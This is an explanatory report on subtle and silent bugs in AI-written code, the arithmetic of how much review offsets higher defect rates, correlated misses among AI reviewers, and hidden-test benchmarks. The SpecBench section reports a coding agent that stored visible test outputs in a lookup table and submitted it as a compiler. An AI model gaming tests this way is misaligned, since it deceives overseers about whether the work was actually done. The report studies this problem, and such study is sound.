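# Subtle errors in AI-generated code and the reliability of AI code reviewers

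## Subtle errors, silent bugs and automated code review

Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text and produce new text on request, including computer programs. AI-written code is code written mainly by a language model, whether or not a person edited it afterwards. Much of it comes from coding agents, which are language models that edit files, run commands and report a task as done. An AI reviewer is a language model that inspects a finished code change and reports defects or gives a verdict.

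A subtle error is a mistake in code that looks right to the person or model checking it and usually passes the available tests. A silent bug makes a program give wrong results when it runs, without a crash, an exception (a program's built-in error signal) or a warning. Many bugs are both.

### Errors that stop a program and errors that do not

The easiest errors to find are those that keep a program from running at all. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) reviews 72 studies and includes an example in which GPT-4 left out a closing parenthesis. Python rejects such a file before running any of it. Other errors appear only with particular inputs. GPT-3.5 wrote a function to check whether the keys of a dictionary were all lower case or all upper case. The function works on text but crashes when it reaches a key that is a number.

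A logic bug produces no such signal. Codex, an early code model from OpenAI, wrote a function that should return the smallest number of changes needed to make a list alternate, as 3, 1, 3, 1 does. The function runs, but it counts one change for the first two entries without checking whether they already differ, so it returns 1 for the list 3, 1 when the answer is 0. All three models are old, but the difference between crashes and logic bugs matters more with current agents. An agent that runs its own code can use a crash message to find and repair the fault, but a logic bug produces no error message.

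Programmers usually look for such errors with tests. A test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the answer the test's author expects, so passing it shows that the code works on that input. Gao and colleagues reprint a test for a function that should find the largest divisor of a number, other than the number itself. The test checks that the function returns 5 for 15 and 1 for 3. A function that divides its input by three and rounds down passes both checks, but it returns 3 for 10, when the right answer is 5.

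Researchers therefore often judge code with hidden tests, which the code's author cannot see, and these catch errors that the visible tests miss. Hidden tests are also finite, so they can miss errors too. A test can also be wrong. If a coding agent misreads a request and then writes both the function and its tests, both may contain the same misreading, in which case the tests pass despite the error.

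### From request to merge

A change to a software project begins with a request, such as to fix a bug or add a feature. The author, who may be a person or a coding agent, edits a copy of the repository (the project's files and their history), adds tests and runs them. The author then opens a pull request, which proposes the change for others to review before it enters the project. A server usually then runs the project's tests again. A reviewer reads the diff, a listing of the lines that the change adds and removes, and leaves comments. The author replies or revises the code, sometimes over several rounds, until someone approves the change and merges it. A defect that passes every check and reaches users is called an escaped defect.

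Human review is slow. At the network company Cloudflare, the median wait for a first review was often hours, and the review itself was often a few quibbles about variable names, according to the company's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026). An AI reviewer can start immediately. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* describes a setup in which the server that runs automated checks also prompts a language model to review the code. The model returns its findings in a fixed format, and a script posts them as comments beside the relevant lines. Some teams only let the AI reviewer comment, while others let it block a merge.

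How much an AI reviewer can find depends on what it is given. The simplest kind receives only the diff, perhaps with a few surrounding lines. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) note in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that most earlier attempts at automated review worked this way. This is the fastest approach, but it misses how a change interacts with the rest of the code. Suppose a change makes a function return milliseconds instead of seconds. The changed lines can be correct, but the bug is in an unchanged file that still expects seconds.

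A reviewer with access to the whole repository can open that file, and one that can also run code can try the change. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) describes an agent that does this. The agent starts the changed software, opens a browser or sends requests as a user would, and posts its commands, outputs and screenshots to the pull request with a verdict. If several different approaches fail, it reports what it could not verify.

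Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI compared a GPT-5 reviewer given only the diff with one that could also access the repository and run code. The second reviewer caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Because the two abilities were added together, the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

### Recall, precision and false rejection

A reviewer can fail by missing a defect or by reporting one that does not exist. In a hypothetical example, a reviewer examines 100 changes, 20 of which contain one defect each.

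| | Reviewer reports a defect | Reviewer reports nothing | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Change has a defect | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Change is correct | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

Recall is the share of real defects that the reviewer finds, here 14 of 20, or 70%. This assumes that the 14 reports name the actual defects. A reviewer can flag a faulty change for the wrong reason, and the scorer decides whether that counts as a find. Precision is the share of reported defects that are real, here 14 of 22, or 64%. A false rejection is a verdict that correct code is wrong. The reviewer made this error on 8 of the 80 correct changes, a rate of 10%.

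Precision depends on how common defects are, so a figure measured on one project may not apply to another. Suppose the same reviewer checks 1,000 changes, of which only 50 are faulty. If it still catches 70% of faulty changes and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones, it finds 35 defects and rejects 95 correct changes, and its precision falls to 27%.

False alarms cost time, and developers who meet too many of them stop reading. Trębacz and colleagues write the expected value of a review comment as

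$$P(\text{correct})\,C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - P(\text{incorrect})\,C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

where $C_{\text{saved}}$ is the cost that a correct finding avoids, $C_{\text{verification}}$ is the cost of a person checking the comment, and $C_{\text{false alarm}}$ is the damage a wrong one does. They accepted somewhat lower recall in return for higher precision. The formula does not always favour that choice: where a missed bug would waste weeks of computing, $C_{\text{saved}}$ is large, and even a fairly doubtful comment is worth a look.

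### Why machine learning code hides bugs well

Machine learning code builds a model by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, called weights, to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training data. According to Gwardys (2026), in *torchtest2*, such code is hard to test because it is a numerical program whose correct output nobody knows. A programmer who can write down what a sorting function should return for a given list still can't write down what the loss of a new model should be after a thousand training steps.

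In software testing, an oracle is a way to decide whether an output is correct. In *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) sorted silent bugs into nine types and found that eight have no fully general oracle. One common substitute is to run the same operation on a CPU and a GPU and compare the results. This catches numerical disagreements but misses any mistake that produces the same result on both.

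Training also tends to partly work when the code is wrong. The optimizer, the routine that updates the weights, lowers whatever loss the program computes by adjusting whatever weights it controls. Gwardys lists a layer that the model defines but never calls, and an optimizer that the programmer created before replacing the model's final layer, so that the new layer never learns. The loss still falls somewhat in both cases. A falling loss shows that a model is fitting the data it receives, but not that the data, the starting weights or the updates are right. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a model with wrongly loaded weights that continued to train without raising an error.

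Randomness in training can also hide bugs. Training usually starts from random weights or shuffles its data, and rounding differs with the order in which processors add numbers. Wen and colleagues cite a 2020 measurement in which identical training runs, with their random seeds fixed, differed in accuracy by up to 2.9 percentage points. A bug that lowers accuracy by one point is therefore practically impossible to detect in a single comparison. In *TTrace*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025) reproduced a bug in Megatron-LM, a widely used framework for training across many GPUs. The bug made the program look up wrong values for some words. The loss took 4,000 steps, or more than six hours, to drift 3% from that of a correct run. Developers commonly start to worry when the gap reaches a few percent.

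Some bugs, such as data leakage, improve the reported result. Leakage happens when information from the test data, or from the answer itself, reaches a model during training and inflates its measured performance. People usually don't look for a fault when the score is good, as they would if it were disappointing.

### A worked example: the average of two averages

Language models train on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the program computes the average loss over a batch of text, then the gradient of that loss, which the optimizer uses to adjust each weight. Large batches often don't fit in a GPU's memory, so engineers split them into micro-batches, add up the gradients and update the weights once at the end. *Gradient accumulation*, a page in Hugging Face's Transformers manual, gives an example in which four micro-batches of 8 examples replace one batch of 32. The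 update should be the same as if the whole batch had fit in memory.

Take two micro-batches, one with 10 tokens and a mean loss of 4, the other with 90 tokens and a mean loss of 2.

| Micro-batch | Tokens | Mean loss | Summed loss | Weight per token, correct | Weight per token, averaging the means |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Short | 10 | 4 | 40 | 1/100 | 1/20 |
| Long | 90 | 2 | 180 | 1/100 | 1/180 |

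The correct average is the summed loss over all tokens, (40 + 180) / 100 = 2.2. Averaging the two means gives (4 + 2) / 2 = 3.0. Each token in the short micro-batch then counts nine times as heavily as a token in the long one. The gradient inherits the same weights, so the mistake changes what the model learns as well as the number on the screen. For $G$ micro-batches with summed losses $L_i$ and token counts $m_i$, the two quantities are

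$$\text{correct} = \frac{\sum_i L_i}{\sum_i m_i} \qquad\qquad \text{wrong} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i \frac{L_i}{m_i}$$

and they agree whenever all the $m_i$ are equal. In simplified Python, the wrong version looks like this:

```python
for batch in micro_batches:
    loss = cross_entropy(model(batch.inputs), batch.labels)
    (loss / len(micro_batches)).backward()   # add to the gradient
optimizer.step()                             # update the weights
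```

The correct version counts the tokens first:

```python
total = sum(count_targets(batch.labels) for batch in micro_batches)
for batch in micro_batches:
    loss = cross_entropy(model(batch.inputs), batch.labels, reduction="sum")
    (loss / total).backward()
optimizer.step()
```

A careful reader could easily approve the wrong version, because dividing by the number of micro-batches looks like the right normalization. The error arises because `cross_entropy` returns a mean unless the programmer asks for a sum, and the code doesn't show this default. A test with sequences of equal length passes because the two formulas then agree. The error can also go in either direction. If the two mean losses are swapped, the correct average becomes 3.8, while the faulty loop still gives 3.0.

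This bug occurred in Hugging Face's Transformers library. Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) explains that the library computed the loss inside each model's own code, while a separate component, the Trainer, handled accumulation and relied on that loss. A reviewer who saw only one of the two pieces would have had little chance of finding the bug. *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), by Unsloth, a company that makes training software, reports that a researcher noticed the problem in 2021, but it received little attention until another researcher rediscovered it in October 2024. One popular theory was that rounding caused the problem. When Unsloth removed the division by token count, the loss curves for different micro-batch sizes matched, which showed that the division was at fault. Rounding did have a small effect. It moved the trained weights a distance of 0.0068 from those of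 full-batch training, while the faulty method moved them 0.0196 to 0.0286, and further as it used more micro-batches.

The current library divides by the token count, but a custom loss function has to accept that count as an argument. Otherwise the Trainer divides by the number of micro-batches, which brings back the old mistake.

Whether 3.0 is a mistake depends on what the programmer wanted, which a reviewer cannot determine from the code alone. Fireworks AI, which offers model training as a service, lets users choose whether to divide the accumulated gradient by the number of tokens or the number of sequences. With one sequence in each micro-batch, the faulty loop above gives every sequence equal weight, which a programmer might have intended.

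### The range of silent bugs in deep learning libraries

Wrong averages are one of several types of silent bug. In *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*, Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021) examined 1,168 closed bug reports about Keras, the programming interface of Google's TensorFlow library, and found 77 reproducible silent bugs. They sorted these into seven types and rated each bug from 1 to 4 by how deep its effect went. Level 1 bugs affect only what appears on the screen, level 2 the information a user gets about the model, level 3 how the model operates, and level 4 its results.

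| Type | Share of the 77 bugs | One reported case | Level of that case |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Wrong calculation | 29.9% | Average loss ignores that the last batch is smaller | 2 |
| Wrong parameter setting | 20.8% | Setting the learning rate to zero does not stop the updates | 3 |
| Wrong displayed message | 19.5% | A progress bar floods the screen | 1 |
| Wrong save or reload | 13.0% | Accuracy falls from 100% to 50% after saving and loading | 4 |
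| Wrong resulting shape | 7.8% | A custom layer reports the wrong output dimensions | 2 |
| Performance degradation | 5.2% | Repeated calls use ever more memory and run 25 times slower | 3 |
| Wrong structure | 3.9% | Wrapping a model creates duplicate layers | 2 |

The wrong-calculation case in the table resembles the accumulation bug. Keras averaged a batch of two examples with mean loss 10 and a batch of one example with loss 9, and reported 9.5 instead of 9.67. The error affected only the reported figure, so the bug is level 2. The same error in Transformers affected the gradient, which would probably make it level 4 on this scale. A bug's type is therefore a poor guide to its harm, although wrong calculations included more level-4 bugs (13) than any other type.

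These shares describe bugs that somebody noticed, reported and got fixed, so they may well understate the kinds that are hardest to see. One of the 103 developers who answered the team's survey said of wrong parameter settings, "I may have not noticed it if the model converges anyway". Zhang and colleagues searched for bugs that nobody had reported. They added categories to the Keras types, such as wrong gradients and different results from two ways of running the same program, and used language models to write tests based on old bug reports. In PyTorch, the library on which Megatron-LM and many other training systems run, they found 31 new silent bugs. Of these, 23 had been there for more than three years, and comparing results from a CPU and a GPU would have exposed only one.

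## How much review it takes to offset a higher error rate

Code with more defects can be as safe to use as code with fewer if review catches a large enough share of them. Simple arithmetic gives that share. The error rates and catch rates in the worked examples are illustrative unless a source is named.

### The break-even point

Suppose that an average human-written change contains $d$ defects that get past the tests and other checks, and that an average AI-written change contains $k$ times as many. Review then catches a share $r$ of them, and the author fixes what it catches. Each AI-written change reaches users with $kd(1-r)$ defects, which is no more than in unreviewed human code when

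$$k(1-r) \le 1, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad r \ge 1 - \frac{1}{k}.$$

If AI-written code has 1.7 times the defect rate, review must catch at least 41% of the defects that reach it to offset the increase. A review that catches a third of them can offset a defect rate at most 1.5 times as high.

The share $r$ is usually lower than a reviewer's recall on an arbitrary set of bugs. It is measured on the defects that the other checks missed, which tend to be harder, and it counts only those that the author then fixes. If a reviewer finds 60% of the missed defects and the author correctly fixes 80% of those found, $r$ is 48%. The formula weights every defect equally, so a team that mostly fears a few expensive failures should work out $k$ and $r$ for those alone.

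Many teams review human code too, so matching unreviewed human code is a low standard. If both kinds of code get the same review, they lose the same share of their defects and the ratio between them is still $k$. If review catches half of the defects in human code, AI-written code with a $k$ of 1.7 needs a review that catches 71% to match it. The same reviewer may also do worse on AI-written code, as Trębacz and colleagues found with OpenAI's own reviewer, and the ratio after review is then higher than $k$.

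Review can also add defects, which the formula leaves out. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model write solutions to 116 programming-contest problems and another read each solution and return a final version, without running any code. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 106 of the problems alone. When GPT-5.5 reviewed those solutions, it repaired 3 of the 10 faulty ones and broke 13 of the 106 correct ones, which left 96 correct. Review helped a lot when the roles were reversed. GPT-5.5 solved 83 alone, and Claude repaired 26 of its 33 failures while breaking 5 correct solutions. When Claude reviewed its own solutions, it repaired 3 and broke 3.

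If a share $p$ of changes is faulty and review breaks a share $b$ of the correct ones, review lowers the number of faulty changes only when

$$p\,r > (1-p)\,b.$$

This condition is harder to meet when the original code is better, because there are fewer errors to fix and more correct code that a reviewer could break. A reviewer that only leaves comments can still introduce errors if the author follows a mistaken comment.

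### The effect of volume

Models also make code cheaper, so a team may merge many more changes than before. If the number of changes grows by a factor $v$, keeping the total number of escaped defects constant requires

$$r \ge 1 - \frac{1}{kv}.$$

With eight times as many changes, review must catch 87.5% of defects even if AI-written code is no worse than human code.

| Defect rate relative to human code ($k$) | Same number of changes | Twice as many | Eight times as many |
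|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0% | 50% | 87.5% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 67% | 92% |
| 1.7 | 41% | 71% | 93% |

Holding the total constant is a strict standard, since eight times as many changes presumably also bring more benefit. The rate per change matters to someone deciding whether to trust a particular change, while the total matters to the engineers who repair failures. Higher volume can also lower $r$. If the same people review eight times as many changes, each change gets an eighth as much of their time, and they will probably catch less when they need to catch more.

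### What a weak verdict is worth

Some AI reviewers only accept or reject a change. Suppose 10% of changes are wrong, and the reviewer accepts 95% of the correct ones but also 85% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 changes, it accepts 855 correct and 85 wrong, so about 9% of the accepted changes are wrong, compared with 10% before review. The reviewer rejects 60 changes, and 45 of those are correct.

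The odds that an accepted change is wrong equal the original odds multiplied by the ratio of the two acceptance rates:

$$\frac{1}{9} \times \frac{0.85}{0.95} \approx 0.099, \quad \text{or about } 9\%.$$

The reviewer accepts 95% of correct code, but this helps little if it accepts wrong code about as often. To bring the share of wrong changes among those it accepts down to 5%, it would have to reject 55% of the wrong changes while still accepting 95% of the correct ones.

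### Reviewers that miss the same defects

An obvious remedy is a second reviewer. If each reviewer finds half of the defects and their misses are independent, both miss a quarter, and together they find 75%. If their misses are correlated, the second reviewer mostly finds what the first already found. For two reviewers that each miss a share $m$, with correlation $\rho$ between their misses,

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m).$$

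With $m = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.6$, this is 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40, so the pair finds 60%.

| Correlation of misses | Found by the pair | Largest $k$ that the pair offsets |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 75% | 4.0 |
| 0.3 | 67.5% | 3.1 |
| 0.6 | 60% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 2.0 |

Misses can correlate even when the reviewers have nothing in common, because some defects are harder for everyone. Suppose half of the defects are easy and half are hard, and every reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each easy defect and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. Each reviewer's recall is 50%. Two reviewers who never communicate both miss 1% of the easy defects and 81% of the hard ones, or 41% overall. Together they find 59%, and the correlation of their misses is 0.64. Ten such reviewers would find only 83%, whereas ten with the same recall but independent misses would find 99.9%.

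Eckhardt and Lee (1985) developed a theory of coincident failures in programs that different people write from the same specification. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) extended it to fault-finding methods in *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*. How well a combination of methods works depends on how effective each one is and how much they tend to miss the same faults. This also applies to repeating a single method, because the second application is not independent of the first.

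### Tests of independence

The classic test of independence used programs rather than reviewers. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. This makes the system much more reliable only if the versions fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson tested this condition in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

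Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from one specification and were told not to discuss it. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program. Six versions never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. At least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on only about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

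Some of the shared faults were subtle errors in mathematics. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives a different answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, or that compilers and tests remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. The second explanation matters for code review because a reviewer sees only the mistakes that remain after testing. The experiment used one small program, and Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

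*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents in place of students. The 69 programs came from combinations of five agent systems, a range of models and three programming languages, and 48 of them passed the 200 tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake was to draw the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. Programs written by different agents in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs.

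Majority voting still cut the average number of failed inputs from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. Voting did almost nothing about the shared mistake, so the 95th percentile of failures fell only from 429 to 419.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern over 224 contest-style problems and twelve mostly older or smaller models. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved 24% of the expected gain.

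Studies differ on whether models' errors become more alike as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors on multiple-choice questions correlate more strongly when both models are accurate or come from the same developer. Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models in their set failed in more distinctive ways than the weaker ones, although programs written by the same strong model still tended to fail together.

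Experiments also show that repeated AI reviews tend to miss the same errors. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra read 110 faulty Python functions eight times each. The functions had all passed their visible tests but failed hidden ones. One reading caught 10.7% of them on average. Eight independent readings would have caught about 60%, but these eight caught 30%. Of the correct functions, 16% were rejected at least once. Accepting only code that passes all eight readings would therefore let through 70% of the faulty functions and 84% of the correct ones, so passing is only weak evidence that a function is correct.

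A second review may catch more errors if a different model does it. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of Korean-language work, a third of them code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by Claude, which had also written the material, found 64 of the errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85, compared with about 96 expected if the two reviews had missed errors independently. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. Song also scored the reviews with an automatic matcher whose results nobody checked by hand, and the mixed pair's result was the highest of several possible pairings.

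Human and model reviewers also overlap in the bugs they catch. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the first five findings of a reviewer based on Claude Opus 5 covered 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before a merge, but only 64.2% of the bugs that reviewers had missed and people found later. The lower figure is closer to $r$ and would offset a $k$ of up to 2.8, although it leaves out any bugs that nobody has found yet. In the same paper, people and the model together catch 82.1% of bugs. This is the average of 64.2% and 100%, so it depends on weighting the bugs found before and after the merge equally.

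### Whether checking is easier than writing

The case for AI review often rests on the idea that checking is easier than writing. Finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but anyone can check a proposed set of factors by multiplying them. Trębacz and colleagues similarly argue that writing a correct code change often takes a broad search, while showing that a change is wrong usually takes a few well-chosen checks. A single failing input is enough to show that a change is wrong. If this is right, a model could reliably review code that it could not reliably write, and a small amount of computing used for review could prevent many errors. Their measurements of reviewer effort support this for bugs that people had already identified.

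A reviewer can also send back code that it can't follow and ask for a simpler version, without deciding whether the original is correct. A reviewer that does this will reject more correct code.

The comparison with factoring fails when nobody knows what the defect is. If someone supplies an input on which a program fails, checking it takes one run. A reviewer has to find that input first, without knowing whether it exists, and the easy check happens only when the author reads the reviewer's report. Failing to find a bug proves little, because the reviewer may have looked in the wrong place. An author can also stick to methods they understand, while a reviewer has to deal with whatever the author chose.

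*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) measured how hard it is for coding agents to find bugs without a hint. The researchers took 20 open-source projects as they stood at the start of 2025 and listed 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Agents searching a whole repository found less than 1% of them. When the researchers split each repository into small groups of files and started a separate session for each group, recall rose roughly tenfold, and the best of ten models reached 20.8%. These figures don't apply directly to pull request review, where the reviewer has much less code to search.

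The agents in that study found bugs, but mostly not the ones that maintainers went on to fix. A panel of models judged 84% of the findings that were not on the list to be real, and its verdicts largely matched a human grader's. The agents reported more errors in arithmetic and comparisons, while the maintainers more often fixed missing support for some kind of input. Repeated runs of one model overlapped with each other far more than with the maintainers' fixes, so running the model again would be a poor way to find the bugs it missed.

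Errors are even harder to find when the code's purpose is not written down. Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, argues that a reviewer without a specification can only check the code against itself. In his first small experiment, Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as an off-by-one error, in every run. In another, a function used a straight line to estimate interest rates between two dates, but bond markets use a logarithmic curve. Claude missed this in all five runs and raised a different concern. Another function swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Claude approved the swapped values every time, while Gemini caught the mistake every time. Zietsman chose the bugs to test his argument, so the experiments show that such misses happen but not how often.

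Dong offers a larger but indirect piece of evidence. The first three groups of models missed the fault in 57 of the 110 faulty functions on every reading. Two models then examined these 57 cases and agreed that in 44 of them the written description didn't determine what the hidden tests expected. A reviewer can still guess the intended behavior, and some did in other unclear cases.

When a rule is written down, a reviewer can compare the code with it instead of searching for errors. In Zietsman's first attempt at the experiment with industry conventions, comments in the code stated each convention, so Claude could check the code against them. He had to remove those comments to test whether the model knew the conventions itself. But in ordinary work, someone has to know that a rule matters before they can write it down, and stating precisely what a program should do can take as much effort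 as writing the program.

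## Hidden-test experiments on AI-written code

How much review AI-written code needs depends on how many defects remain after it passes its own tests. Researchers count these defects by running hidden tests on code that a model has reported as finished. Weak tests are an old problem. HumanEval, an early benchmark of small Python tasks, had too few tests, and some of them were wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that only 83 of 1,988 test-passing patches from an older repair tool were correct.

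### Recurring kinds of error

In the November 2026 revision of their survey, which now covers 126 studies, Gao and colleagues sort bugs in AI-written code into six groups. Studies most often report functional bugs, where the code computes the wrong thing, and stability bugs, where it crashes, handles errors badly, runs slowly or is hard to maintain. The other groups are syntax errors, problems with memory, files and other system resources, faults in test code, and bugs that the original studies described too vaguely to classify. This ranking partly reflects what researchers chose to study. Half of the papers used existing public datasets such as HumanEval, and the survey leaves out papers mainly about security.

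Most of the subtle errors are functional bugs, which need not crash the program. A model may choose the wrong algorithm, or call the right function with two arguments swapped. In one case, a model wrote a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) for a lease with amounts in US dollars, but the code treated them as amounts of the cryptocurrency Ether.

The survey also cites a questionnaire of 34 people who use language models to write code. They found most bugs easy to identify, especially with an editor that checks code as they type. The hard ones came from a misread request, an unconfirmed assumption, or a forgotten edge case (an unusual input that the code should still handle). Bugs from misread requests were also the hardest to fix, because the developer often had to start again with a new prompt or rewrite much of the code by hand.

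### Large programs built against visible tests

Forgotten cases become more common when a program has many parts that must work together. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured this with 30 tasks, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, most of which check one feature at a time. The hidden tests check the same features in combination. A reference program passes both sets, so the requirements are at least consistent with each other.

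Nearly every agent passed almost all of the visible tests. On the hidden tests, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower, depending on how the researchers organized its repeated attempts. The gap tended to grow with program size. The 90th percentile of the gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. But size explained only about a fifth of the variation, and some small tasks were hard too.

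In the SQL database task, for example, agents often wrote a separate piece of code for each operation in a query. SQL is a language for querying databases, and a query can join two tables, group the rows and then filter the groups. Each piece of code passed its own tests, but the grouping code couldn't find columns that the join had brought in from another table. This fault would be hard to see in any one function. One program with the fault passed all the visible tests and about 35% of the hidden ones, though that percentage is rough because the task has only 11 hidden tests.

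Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score is meant to measure. The label fits a few of their cases very well. One agent was asked to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a program that looked up the answers there. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure kept the lookup table because its visible score was higher.

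Deliberate exploits like this were rare. Most of the gap came from features that failed when combined and from missed edge cases, which are mistakes a programmer can make without trying to cheat. Some of the gap may exist because the hidden tests were harder. The stronger models had smaller gaps, which fits either explanation.

Adding visible tests helped only sometimes. When the researchers showed agents tests that combined features, the gap on the SQL task fell from 35 points to 9, but on the C compiler task it rose by 25 points. They also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in a separate project. It had passed all of the more than 900 programs its developers ran from a standard compiler test suite, but it failed about 17% of the hidden tests, mostly because it accepted invalid programs, such as one that passes three arguments to a function with two parameters.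 The standard suite contains only valid programs, so it could not have exposed this problem.

### Foresight-SWE: defects that someone fixed later

*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) takes its hidden tests from the history of real projects, whereas SpecBench's come from its designers. The paper's benchmark, Foresight-SWE, consists of pairs of pull requests in which the second fixes a defect that the first introduced. The agent gets only the first task, and the tests from the second show whether it made the same mistake as the original human author.

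One pair comes from pytest, a tool that runs Python tests. A contributor changed pytest to recognize a virtual environment, a folder that holds a project's installed packages, by looking for a marker file that Python normally creates. The change passed review and was merged, but environments made with conda, a popular package manager, don't contain that file. For conda users, pytest began running the tests of installed packages as if they were the project's own. Users reported the problem 23 days after the merge, and a second pull request fixed it two days later.

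To find such pairs, Patel and colleagues searched for comments in which a maintainer named the change that had caused a bug. Such comments are rare, so for more than 90% of the pairs they traced the repaired lines back to the pull request that had last changed them. Tracing often identifies the wrong change, such as one that only moved the lines, so they had language models check each link. They then rebuilt the old versions of each project and ran the tests. They kept a pair only if the tests from the second pull request failed on the code as the first had left it. Of 11,609 candidate pairs, 492 passed every check, and the benchmark uses 212 of them from 35 repositories in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Go.

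A language model wrote the task descriptions from the original pull requests. Further checks removed descriptions that gave away the later defect or required the faulty approach. The median time between the two pull requests was 88 days. A language model estimated that 125 of the 212 defects, once known, would take a developer less than 15 minutes to repair.

Averaged over eleven models, agents solved 60.7% of the stated tasks, but only 14.8% while also passing the tests for the later defect. About three-quarters of the solutions that did what the task asked still had the defect. Claude Opus 5 did best at avoiding it, solving 77.8% of the stated tasks and 24.5% without the defect. Qwen3.8 Flash Next solved 92.0% of the stated tasks, but only 20.8% without the defect.

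All eleven models failed one task in which the repair takes a single line. A library builds a class from a list of fields, and a user can supply a function that edits the list first. The task was to check the order of the fields after this function runs instead of before. In simplified form, the obvious solution is:

```python
fields = edit_fields(fields)     # the user's function
check_order(fields)              # reads the fields once
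build_class(fields)              # reads them again
```

Users often supplied a function that returns a generator, a Python object that produces its items one at a time and can be read only once. The order check uses up the items, so `build_class` finds none. The later fix copies the items into a tuple, a fixed list that code can read repeatedly:

```python
fields = tuple(edit_fields(fields))
```

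Every line of the first version looks right, and the code works for any function that returns an ordinary list. To find the error, a reader has to ask what other kinds of object the user's function might return, which isn't mentioned in the changed lines or the task.

### Finding a defect and repairing it

An agent could fail these tests because it never thought of the defect or because it couldn't write the repair. To distinguish these causes, Patel and colleagues gave five of the models the code from just before the human fix, with a description of the problem. The models repaired 91.2% of the defects on average. The same models had avoided only 19.9% when nobody told them about the defect.

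The comparison is a little unfair to the models because in the main experiment they also had to complete the original task, which these five did 74.5% of the time. But if that were the only added difficulty, the expected score would be roughly 0.745 × 0.912, or 68%. Most of the shortfall must come from not noticing the problem. This agrees with the results on unguided bug searches in the previous section, and it means that most of a reviewer's work is identifying the defect.

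Silent defects were harder to avoid than defects that raised an error. The models completed the task and avoided the defect only 12.5% of the time in the 129 tasks with a silent defect, compared with 18.5% in the 83 tasks where the defect raised an error. The stated tasks in the silent group were slightly harder, but this explains only part of the difference. Among solutions that completed the stated task, about 21% avoided the defect when it was silent and 29% when it raised an error. Ten of the eleven models did worse on silent defects, and the exception was the weakest model.

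### Asking the agent to look again

If agents can repair the problems they notice, asking them to look harder may help. Patel and colleagues tested two ways of doing this with three models. One was a proactive prompt, which told the agent to work out, before, during and after writing the code, which edge cases the description might have left out. The other was self-review, in which the agent finished its patch, ran the review command built into Claude Code or Codex, and repaired whatever it found. The table converts their percentages into numbers of tasks, out of 212.

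| Model | Setting | Not solved | Solved, with the later defect | Solved, without it |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
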